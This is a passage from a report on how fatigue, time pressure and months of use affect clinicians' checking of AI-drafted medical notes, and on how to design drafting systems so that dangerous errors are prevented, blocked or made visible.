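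However, the sleep-deprived sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. Nobody worked without the software when tired, so the experiment cannot show whether the software protected them. The participants also finished the last session in 73 minutes, compared with 103 when alert, which does not suggest that they were checking more carefully. More worryingly, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and a clinician who checks only the statements that look doubtful depends on that kind of judgement.

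Other research on sleep loss gives some reason to expect tired clinicians to check less. The review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* reports that fatigued people tend to value short-term rewards over long-term ones. For a clinician with 20 unsigned notes, the short-term reward is to sign them and go home. The Berlin students had no such incentive because their sessions had a fixed length. The military personnel could go home once they finished their last session, which may be one reason they completed it so quickly.

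### Radiologists late in the day and overnight

Radiology offers some of the best clinical evidence on fatigue and detection, because researchers can test radiologists on images whose correct reading is already known. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) asked 40 radiologists and residents to look for fractures in 60 bone examinations before and after a day of clinical reading.

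The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a fracture more suspicious than one without. Accuracy fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after work, which means the share of such pairs that readers ranked wrongly rose from about 12% to about 15%. The researchers had chosen the cases, so harder patients at the end of the day cannot explain the fall.

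Evidence from real night shifts is harder to interpret. Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues reported in *Radiology* in 2020 that radiologists reading out-of-hours body CT scans made errors in about 3% of them on overnight assignments and about 2% on daytime assignments. A radiologist on nights is short of sleep, working against the body clock and often alone, and the patients may be sicker. The comparison cannot separate these influences, so a hospital could not use it to decide which one to address to reduce errors.

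Both studies concern finding something in an image without AI advice. They make it plausible that a tired clinician would also miss more errors in text, but neither measured this.

### Orders and prescriptions over the clinic day

Outside radiology, most of the clinical evidence concerns what doctors order at different hours. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2019) found that primary care clinicians ordered breast cancer screening at 8 a.m. for 64% of the patients who were due for it. The rate fell to 49% by 11 a.m., rose to 56% at noon and fell to 48% by 5 p.m. Colorectal cancer screening orders fell from 37% at 8 a.m. to 23% at 5 p.m.

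*Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder et al., 2014) reports a similar drift towards the easier choice. Among patients with acute respiratory infections, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Explaining to a patient why an antibiotic won't help usually takes longer than writing the prescription.

Differences between patients could explain part of these trends. People who book the last appointment of the day may be in worse health, in more of a hurry or less interested in screening than those who come at eight. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. Clinics also run late, so a doctor with six minutes left may postpone screening even if she is not tired. The recovery at noon could be due to reduced fatigue or to the schedule having caught up.

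Many writers attribute these patterns to "decision fatigue", the idea that each decision uses up some mental capacity and makes people more likely to take the default. It draws on laboratory work on "ego depletion", the hypothesis that one act of self-control weakens the next. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, repeated one such experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

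In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) also found no support for decision fatigue in clinical work. Chance largely determined who handled which case in their setting, so a harder or easier mix of patients late in a shift was unlikely to bias the results.

These failed replications weaken one explanation for the afternoon decline, but the decline remains. A patient who was due for screening and left without an order is no better off if the cause was a late-running clinic. The replications also provide little evidence about sleep loss, since the laboratory tasks lasted minutes and the participants had not been up all night. Designers can use the clinic data to learn whether clinicians do less late in a session, but they have weak grounds for assuming that clinicians can make only a fixed number of good decisions each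 day.

Clinical software can also add to the workload. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), an opinion piece, cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more frequent alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. This is an association based on self-report, but if it holds, a system that requires many small checks may contribute to fatigue in the clinicians it relies on to do them.

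### Time pressure

Time pressure is easier to study than fatigue because researchers need only a timer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories use to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

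| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI helped on average, with or without the countdown. The experts relied on it somewhat more when hurried, a statistically significant difference.

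To count overturned judgements, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold and the expert then switched to the wrong side, matching the AI's estimate. This happened in about 7% of AI-assisted estimates, with or without the countdown. The 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right, so this figure is not a miss rate. The share would be higher among only the cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had first been right.

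The AI's advice also moved experts to the correct side of the threshold 29 times, compared with 38 moves to the wrong side. By this count, following the AI across the threshold did slightly more harm than good, which a buyer would miss by looking only at the reduction in average error.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that haste made the overturned judgements worse rather than more frequent, since the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. With only 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, chance could easily produce that gap. The equal counts also don't rule out an effect on frequency. Even if every estimate were independent, the data would be compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points.

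The design also lacked a second estimate made without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same person may give a different answer on another day, so some of the 38 overturned judgements may have been ordinary variation around the threshold rather than deference to the AI. That would not easily explain the greater reliance under the countdown, because both conditions lacked that second estimate.

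Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure of a full worklist. A countdown limits every case equally, whereas a clinician with 30 cases to finish can choose which ones to rush. Some of the studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite from outside medicine found greater reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less. The NYU comparison of hospital summaries can't show which is more likely, because no group had more than three minutes.

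### How editing changes over months of use

Hospitals and vendors already keep some records that could show whether clinicians check drafts less as they get used to them. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin analysed such records in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (2026). The records came from a large American academic health network that had introduced Abridge, which drafts visit notes from recorded conversations.

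Physicians left about 80% to 90% of the machine-written text unchanged throughout. Compared with their first month, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep the draft at all in months two to five, and about 12 points more likely in months six to twelve. With experience, they also left a larger share of the text unchanged and rated the notes slightly higher.

Aslim and colleagues interpret this as learning. Physicians may have learned to speak during visits in ways that help the software produce better notes, and they did record more audio per note over time. But growing complacency would produce the same trend, and so would better software, since Abridge updates its models. The usage records show how much text physicians kept, but not whether it was correct. To check that, someone would have to compare signed notes from the first and twelfth months with the recordings. The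 network keeps recordings for only 30 days, so an auditor would have to start collecting the sample at launch.

Whatever the reason, these physicians discarded fewer drafts as the year went on, which weakened one safeguard against errors reaching the record.

Smaller studies are less alarming, though they also measure editing rather than accuracy. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, revisions per document fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after a hospital switched on its AI support. They fell from 1.27 to 1.23 in the control group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians wrote some notes with AI and some without, and spent about the same time actively editing each kind, with medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes.

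Clinicians in the emergency study also finished AI-assisted notes for admitted or observed patients 3.4 hours earlier. This could matter more for safety than the editing time, because a doctor who checks a note while still on shift remembers the patient better and has been awake for less time than one who opens it that evening. The study did not test whether the earlier notes contained fewer errors.

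Averages can also hide large differences between physicians. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left about one note in seven unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. With a spread that wide, a hospital's overall editing rate can fall simply because physicians who edit little start using the system more. To detect complacency, a hospital has to follow the same physicians over time, as Aslim and colleagues did.

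None of these studies reports how editing changes from the first hour of a shift to the last.

### How much of this applies to AI drafts

No published study appears to have compared how many errors tired and rested clinicians catch in the same language-model drafts. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial on nursing, still lists the effect of fatigue on clinicians working with algorithms as a subject for future research.

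The claim that tired clinicians miss more errors in drafts is an extrapolation, mainly from studies of radiologists reading images and people watching for rare signals. It is probably right, since reading a draft also requires sustained attention. The claim that tired clinicians defer more to the machine is weaker, because the experiments on sleep loss found no such increase and the Berlin experiment found the opposite. There is direct clinical evidence that hurried experts rely more on AI advice, but it comes from one task and the increase was small. The effect of months of use will remain unknown until someone checks the accuracy of the text that physicians leave unedited.

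Designers can act before these questions are answered. In a simulation, physicians answering patient messages caught only about a third of the errors, even though the experiment was not designed to tire them. If fatigue reduced that catch rate by a fifth, they would miss about 73 of every 100 errors instead of 67. The six extra misses would matter to the patients concerned, but well-rested reviewers would still miss the other 67.

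## Choosing which errors to catch and setting a target

No reviewer catches every error, so anyone designing or buying a drafting system has to decide which errors must not reach a patient and how many of the rest are tolerable. They need to list the kinds of error the system makes, rate each by how much harm it could do and how easily a reader would notice it, and choose a safeguard for each.

### An invented discharge summary

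In this invented case, a 74-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for atrial fibrillation comes into hospital breathless. A scan shows fluid around one lung, called a pleural effusion, which the ward doctors shorten to "PE" in their notes. The scan also shows a lung nodule, a small spot that is usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer, and the radiologist advises a repeat scan in three months. On the fourth day she bleeds from a stomach ulcer, and the doctors stop the apixaban.

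A language model then drafts her discharge summary from the record.

| What happened | What the draft has | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The ward stopped apixaban after the bleed | "Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily" | False statement |
| "PE" meant pleural effusion | "Pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) | False statement |
| The lung nodule needs a repeat scan | Nothing | Missing fact |

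A doctor who remembers the bleed might question the apixaban. But a clot in the lung is a strong reason to take a blood thinner, so the wrong diagnosis makes the wrong prescription look deliberate, and the draft will make sense to anyone who checks it for consistency. Nothing in the draft points to the nodule, and if her family doctor isn't told about it, she may never get the scan.

The errors also have different causes. The model took apixaban from her admission medicines list, which was correct that day. It guessed what the abbreviation meant. It left out the nodule, which was in the last line of a scan report about something else. Telling the doctor to read more carefully would not address any of these causes.

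### Which errors to expect

The most detailed public list of errors covers AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a visit note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. A language model searched every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of eleven searches and for anything else in the other. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of the 5,898 candidates that the first model had rated important enough, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one.

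Several findings can describe the same error, so the table of the five largest groups also gives an estimate of the number of distinct errors.

| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or medication information missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | Ibuprofen becomes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
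| Spoken diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice |
| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 13 | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination |

Two smaller groups covered plans that the note recorded as done, such as a heart tracing that the practice still had to book. Of the 46 findings in these groups, 44 received the most serious grade for harm. Fox and colleagues work at a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, but they did not use its products to count the errors, and they have published their method.

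The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes similar errors in 20 scribes that the province had approved for its health providers. The procurement agency had tested each scribe on the same two simulated conversations. Twelve scribes (60%) recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information such as "no masses found", and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental-health problems in at least one conversation. These figures count products, so they do not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The test may also have missed errors, because it used only two conversations and the vendors generated the notes themselves, so they could have submitted the best of several attempts.

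Patients' complaints add errors that nobody corrected in time. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) drew on 44 stories from people who chose to respond, some of whom had found errors their clinicians had missed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four cases from Healthwatch England's warning. In one, a scribe dropped the word "null" from the result "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have the kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. In the others, a scribe swapped a drug for one with a similar name, left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine, and recorded advice to continue Prozac that the doctor had never given. An error rate can't be calculated from 44 volunteered stories, and Healthwatch England notes that nobody yet knows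 whether scribes make more errors than clinicians writing their own notes. But a designer can add all four cases to the list, because each shows how an error can reach a patient.

UW Medicine (2026) reported a comparison of 11 scribes with 18 clinicians, but it is less useful for this purpose because a quality score does not identify the errors to catch. Both groups wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. According to HealthDay, the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, by as much as 43.8 to 20.3 out of 50 for a patient with back pain. The scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, which suggests that missing facts were a problem. However, the clinicians had no patient to look after while they wrote, and NEJM Clinician reports that two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background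 noise and one had speakers in masks. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier test of the scoring scale's original version, in which two ratings of the same emergency notes barely correlated (0.07), so the scores may be unreliable.

A hospital should still audit its own drafts, especially if they are discharge summaries, which draw on days of records by several authors. The model calls for the census cost about $530. When Fox and colleagues looked at only 115 of the notes, the confidence interval for the share of notes with an error ran from 20.5% to 36.6%. An audit of that size would find the common kinds of error but could not distinguish between two products whose error rates differed by ten percentage points.

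### Why error rates depend on the counting method

Fox and colleagues showed how much their figure depended on the instructions they gave. They had the same model review 1,295 of their candidate errors a second time, with the same evidence but a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, and the lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before signing. The model confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

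A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But between them they dismissed only one of 46 items, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything that looked like a flagged error.

The result also depends on who looks for the errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 385 consultations in five countries by Bergman and colleagues, who were all affiliated with the vendor of the AI scribe they tested. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes if the reviewer was always right, but most of its flags were false alarms if the clinicians were right. The truth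 is probably somewhere in between, and expert opinion may not settle it. When Bergman's team asked ten clinicians in another study whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A hospital that wants no more than 10 faulty notes in 1,000 has to eliminate 84% of its faulty notes if it starts from 6.2%, but 96% if it starts from 24.4%. A vendor could also report a fourfold improvement simply by replacing the automated reviewer with unaided clinicians. Whoever sets the target should therefore write down what counts as an error, who looks for it and which source they compare the draft with, and use the same method before and after any change.

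The method also affects which errors look most common. Missing facts made up 54% to 86% of the errors in the human audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but 23.1% of the findings in their census. Their strict reviewers confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because it is easier to argue that a missing fact wasn't needed than that an invented one belonged in the note. The results are much closer when measured as a share of notes. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In Taylor and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts and reported accidental omissions in 18%. A designer who ranked errors by the census alone would give missing facts too little weight.

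Users can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 32% of 141 British family doctors who used scribes reported errors "often" or "always". In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of two products, physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". A doctor who misses two errors in three will report too few, so a low rate of user-reported errors is weak evidence that a product is safe.

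### Rating harm and visibility

The census used three grades of harm. An error was critical if it could plausibly change treatment or safety, supporting if it made the record worse without changing what happened next, and peripheral if it had no plausible consequence. Written definitions like these help graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two language models grading the importance of the same details barely agreed without definitions (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With definitions, agreement rose to 0.66, although the models and details differed between the two comparisons. Clinicians might agree better than the models did without definitions, but a committee would still be wise to write its definitions before grading.

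However, 476 of the 617 graded findings in the census were critical, so a team cannot decide where to start from the grade alone. It can also consider how quickly the harm would follow and whether anyone else could prevent it. The apixaban in the invented summary could cause another bleed within days, though a pharmacist might query it first. The missing nodule would do no harm for months, but nobody involved later would know there was anything to query.

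To rate visibility, someone can read the draft without the source and judge whether each error looks wrong. The apixaban and pulmonary embolism errors do not look wrong. The reader's memory of the patient also matters, since a doctor who has just finished a telephone call should notice if the note describes a physical examination. Fox and colleagues did not test what clinicians would catch, so these ratings are guesses until a hospital measures catch rates. Those rates can differ widely between kinds of error, as they did in the paediatric discharge trial.

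Notes also often state the same fact more than once. In the companion paper, this was true of 32% of the facts that Fox and colleagues located in their corrected notes. A draft can therefore omit a stopped drug from one section and mention it in another. A careful reader can find the error by noticing the contradiction, but the next doctor may read only the section that is wrong.

Engineers often combine such ratings by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, a method known as failure mode and effects analysis. The product can rank a common nuisance above a rare, fatal error. For example, a nuisance with scores of 2, 9 and 8 comes to 144, while a fatal error with scores of 10, 1 and 8 comes to 80. It is safer to use only severity and difficulty of detection to decide which errors need a safeguard that does not rely on reading, and to use frequency to decide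 which of those to address first.

### How many errors may remain

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 drafts contain 100 errors that could harm a patient, and that clinicians catch a third of them, as physicians did with the patient messages. That leaves 67 errors. At that rate, a hospital that sends out 20,000 summaries a year would miss about 1,330. To reduce the 67 to 10, further safeguards would have to catch 57 of them, or 85%.

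A second check that also catches a third of errors, independently of the first, would catch a third of the remaining 67 and leave 44, still well above 10. For any two independent checks, the share of errors remaining is (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their catch rates. It would take six independent checks in total, each catching a third, to get below 10.

However, checks are seldom independent. If the second check misses all the errors that the first missed, 67 still remain. In the invented summary, "pulmonary embolism" would reassure a second doctor just as it reassured the first. Software that looked for a diagnosis to match each drug would pass the apixaban too. Comparing the draft with the discharge prescription doesn't rely on the diagnosis and would expose the error, because the prescription contains no apixaban. A team choosing a second safeguard therefore needs to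 test both safeguards on the same drafts and record which errors each one misses.

The hospital can also reach its target by preventing errors before anyone reads the draft. If it prevents 85 of the 100, 15 remain, and a clinician who catches a third of those leaves 10. The hospital then depends much less on the clinician. If the catch rate falls to a fifth, because the clinician is tired or the remaining errors are harder to see, the number of errors that get through rises from 10 to 12. Without prevention, the same fall would raise it from 67 to 80.

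A single total can still hide the worst errors. When Ontario scored scribe products, vendors needed 371 out of 530 points. Note accuracy was worth 20 points and a presence in the province 159, and no item had a minimum score at this stage. The Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that a product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Similarly, a product could meet a target of "10 errors in 1,000 drafts" even if all 10 were wrong blood thinners. Separate limits for the most dangerous kinds of error avoid this, although a limit of zero is impossible to verify. Finding no wrong blood thinner in an audit of 1,000 drafts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000.

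### The order of preference among safeguards

The best way to deal with a dangerous error is to remove its source. If that is impossible, the software can block the error or, if it can't do so reliably, make it easy to see. Only the errors that remain should depend on a clinician's vigilance. Workplace safety follows a similar order, with employers trying to remove a hazard before they hand out protective equipment. There is little direct evidence for this order in clinical drafting, but it makes sense because the accuracy of a field that the software fills from the right source doesn't depend on how tired the clinician is.

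The census gives a rough idea of how much removing a source of error could help. The scribes had no access to patient records, so they could not look up a name or sex that the recording did not establish. When Fox and colleagues set aside invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell from 31.3% to 24.8%. The lower figure is a recalculation, not a trial result, and it assumes that a record would have prevented every one of those errors and caused no new ones. The dropped diagnoses may be even simpler to fix. They all came from one product and occurred in both of its note formats, so the vendor could probably prevent many of them by changing the formats.

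Blocking works where the software can apply a definite rule. For example, a doctor cannot physically examine a patient by telephone, so the software can prevent anyone from signing a telephone consultation note that records such an examination. If the rule has exceptions, it will also block correct notes, and clinicians will look for ways around it.

Where no such rule exists, the software can mark what is uncertain, for example by writing "allergies: answer inaudible" instead of guessing. This is weaker than a block because a physician can still sign without resolving the uncertainty, as some did in the dictation study.

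Asking clinicians to be vigilant is the easiest safeguard to introduce and often the first that people propose. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that scribes require users to attest that they have reviewed each note. In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the content. An attestation can establish who is responsible, but it doesn't make a wrong drug name easier to notice.

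The next table applies the order to the invented summary and to some of the errors in the census. The ratings are judgements, and a clinical team would need to make its own.

| Error | Potential harm | Visible in the draft? | First choice | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped drug continued | High, within days | No | Fill the medicines list from the discharge prescription | Block signing while the two differ |
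| "PE" expanded wrongly | High | No | Leave ambiguous abbreviations unexpanded | Have the doctor choose the meaning |
| Follow-up scan missing | High, after months | No | Copy the recommendation from the scan report | Show it beside the draft |
| Examination in a telephone note | Often high | If the doctor remembers the call | Remove the examination section | Block signing |
| Vague timing turned into a date | Usually low | No | Keep the patient's words | Mark the date as inferred |
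| Clumsy wording | Low | Yes | Leave it to the reader | None needed |

The first choice can create its own problems. If the summary leaves "PE" unexpanded, the family doctor, rather than the model, may guess wrongly what it means, so it would be better for the hospital doctor to specify the meaning. Filling in the medicines list automatically helps only if the software uses the right list, because the admission list would put the apixaban back.

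### Leaving a high-risk field out

Some fields are so risky that the software should not write them. In one of the census consultations, the answer a patient with chest pain gave to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the scribe entered an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who later relied on that entry might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. If the scribe wrote nothing about allergies, the existing allergy list would stand, and the clinician would add any new allergy by hand.

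The rule has to cover the whole draft, because a system with no medicines list could still write "she will continue apixaban" in its account of the hospital stay. A reader may also take an empty allergy field to mean the patient has no allergies, so the gap needs a label, such as "see the medication record".

If a field is left out of the draft, a doctor has to complete it by hand, and a hospital can weigh that time against the errors prevented. Suppose the field takes 30 seconds to complete, which adds up to a little over eight hours across 1,000 drafts. If leaving it out prevents 20 harmful errors, doctors spend 25 minutes for each error prevented. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile to prevent a wrong blood thinner, but too long to prevent a wrong date.

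The method works for facts that the clinician is sure to know or that are already reliably recorded. It would not have helped with the lung nodule, because a doctor who had forgotten the scan report would also have left the follow-up field empty.

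## Laying out the output so that errors are visible

Most high-risk facts have to stay in the draft, and their position on the page affects whether a tired doctor will notice an error in them. A language model would normally write the invented discharge summary as a paragraph:

> A 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation came in breathless. A scan showed a pulmonary embolism. On day four she bled from a stomach ulcer, which settled with treatment. She is well enough to go home. The plan is to continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily and for her family doctor to repeat the blood count in one week.

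None of the three errors here looks like an error. The software could instead show the same facts in fields next to the matching entries in the record.

| Field | Draft | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | Continue 5 mg twice daily | Stopped on day four; not on the discharge prescription | Conflict |
| Cause of breathlessness | "PE" (pulmonary embolism) | Scan report: fluid around one lung | Check meaning |
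| Blood count | In one week | Same | None |
| Follow-up of scan findings | Not recorded | Scan report, last line: repeat scan in three months | Gap |

The apixaban error is now obvious, even to a doctor who has forgotten the bleed. The missing scan now appears as a gap, with the radiologist's advice beside it. The wrong diagnosis is harder to spot, but the doctor can at least see that the ward wrote "PE" and that the software interpreted the abbreviation.

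This layout works only if the software finds the right prescription and the right line of the scan report. No published study appears to have tested the whole layout on drafts with known errors, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on studies of its parts.

### Fixed fields for high-risk facts

If a form has a space for allergies and they are left out, the reader can see the blank without remembering the consultation. A paragraph would hide the same omission.

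The gap needs a label, as does a field left out on purpose. "Not recorded" is better than a blank, and a more specific label is better still. The doctor needs to respond differently to "asked, none reported", "not discussed" and "answer inaudible", and she can move on only if the label is the first of these.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that builds summaries for heart-failure patients in a similar way. The software uses the record to answer a preset list of questions about facts that matter in heart failure, then writes the summary from the answers and links key details to their sources. In a pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries reviewed charts more efficiently and no less accurately. This result is encouraging for the format, but it does not show whether physicians would notice a wrong or missing answer.

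Fields can also cause errors. Some AI scribes described a physical examination in notes of telephone calls, perhaps because the note had a heading for one and the model filled it in. A hospital should therefore test whether the software marks a field "not recorded" when the source contains nothing for it.

If 40 of the 60 fields in a long form read "not recorded", doctors will soon stop noticing the words. It is safer to limit the form to facts that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as medicines, allergies, diagnoses and follow-up, and leave the rest as prose. The prose needs its own check, because it can still contradict a field the doctor has corrected.

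### Comparing the draft with the record

A list of current medicines does not show what changed, and many of the dangerous errors concern changes. Suppose the woman in the example arrived on apixaban, a heart-rate drug and a statin, and should leave on the heart-rate drug, the statin and a new drug to protect her stomach. A comparison would group them like this:

- **Stopped:** apixaban (bleeding, day four)
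- **Started:** stomach-protecting drug
- **Unchanged:** heart-rate drug, statin

The doctor can now check whether she intended each change, which is easier than recalling what the list should contain. If the draft still has apixaban under "unchanged", the software can flag the conflict with the prescription.

The comparison fails when both documents contain the same mistake. If a hurried doctor copied the admission list into the discharge prescription, the prescription and the draft would agree about apixaban, and the display would give false reassurance. A better comparison uses a record made independently, such as the nurses' chart of doses given, which would show no apixaban after day four.

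False conflicts are another risk. Hospitals often substitute one brand or strength for another, and a crude comparison will show each substitution as one drug stopped and another started, so doctors learn to dismiss the marks.

No trials appear to have tested medicines comparisons in machine-written drafts. The main argument for them is that they make checking easier. In the prescribing experiments, people who spent less time on the drug references made more errors, so it makes sense to put the relevant entry where clinicians cannot avoid seeing it.

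### Links to the source

A provenance link takes the reader from a statement in the output to the passage or data it came from. NYU Langone added one for every fact in its AI summaries after its study of edited drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Links make verification faster. If a link cuts the time to find a passage from 15 seconds to four, a full check of a note with 40 statements takes less than three minutes instead of ten.

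Clinicians like links from a summary to its source notes. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a design in which clicking any sentence of a summary opened the original note, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it. The 46 clinicians who tried it rated its usability at 86 out of 100 on average, and some said it spared them from scrolling through whole notes. But a usability score does not measure whether the links helped them catch more errors.

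How often clinicians open the links also matters, and the best available figures are low. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) logged every click as 29 Norwegian physicians reviewed three complex patients using a tool that provided summaries with links to the original notes. Each patient's notes ran to between 997 and 3,050 pages. Physicians spent an average of 24 minutes on each patient and opened 2.9 links.

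| | First patient | Second patient | Third patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review time (minutes) | 33.6 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| Links opened | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Links opened per ten minutes | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The shorter reviews explain only part of the fall. Physicians may have grown tired, come to trust the summaries, or clicked more at first to learn how the tool worked. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, so differences between the patients could also explain it. The figures may understate how often people would check an AI draft, because a physician had written most of the summaries and the task was to write a new summary, not to look for errors. The physicians also opened an average of 8.3 notes directly from a list, so they did not rely on the summaries alone. Still, a designer cannot assume that a doctor with 20 drafts to sign will open 40 links in each.

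*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports a trial at Duke Health of a search tool that attaches a citation to each claim and displays the cited passage on a card. Twenty clinicians and other staff, who were asked to verify their work, each completed ten tasks, half with the tool and half with the ordinary record. The tool cut the average time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, and blinded experts found the results no less accurate, complete or relevant, within a margin of half a point out of ten. Nobody used the tool without its citations, so the trial cannot show how much they contributed.

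Clinicians who do open a link may find a passage that supports the error. The apixaban line in the invented draft would link to the admission medicines list, which contains the same drug and dose. The system that Parambath and colleagues tested linked each sentence to the most similar sentence in one note, and classed the match as "verified" if the similarity score was at least 0.70. The apixaban line would probably pass, even though a later note recorded that the ward had stopped the drug. For medicines, linking to the latest entry about the drug would be more useful than linking to the most similar sentence.

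Some models are also poor at citing. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models attached a word-for-word quotation from the source to their clinical claims. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source exactly, but three small models left more than 40% of their claims without a word-for-word quotation. One of them tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and another added a recap with no citations. A hospital that chooses a small model to save money, or to keep data on its own computers, should check how reliably the model cites before relying on links.

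Links are harder to provide for advice, because the evidence is in the medical literature as well as the patient's record. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a study of rare diseases, found that a typical answer from a language model contained 28 clinical claims. A model given guidelines and research abstracts still produced no verifiable citations. Even a sound reference can show only that a treatment works in general, so the doctor has to judge whether it suits this patient.

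Clinicians open few links, so the output should show the source text for the most dangerous facts without a click, as the table for the discharge summary does. The screen has room to do this for perhaps five or ten facts, and the rest can have ordinary links.

### Why links cannot reveal missing facts

Source links do not reveal omissions, because a link has to start from a statement in the summary. Every sentence in the invented summary could link to a genuine passage, and the lung nodule would still be missing.

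To reveal an omission, the display has to start from the source and mark the passages the draft has not used. *CARE* (2026) describes software that does this by showing reviewers source sentences that appear to be missing from a summary. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 documents and independently highlighted 52% of the sentences the software had flagged as missing. The remaining flags may include both facts the clinicians overlooked and unimportant details, but we can't tell which are which because the study did not record whether the clinicians accepted or rejected each flag.

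With the software's help, the clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the sentences that the model had invented in the summaries. The other 44% remained, even though the clinicians had helped write the paper and were looking for errors.

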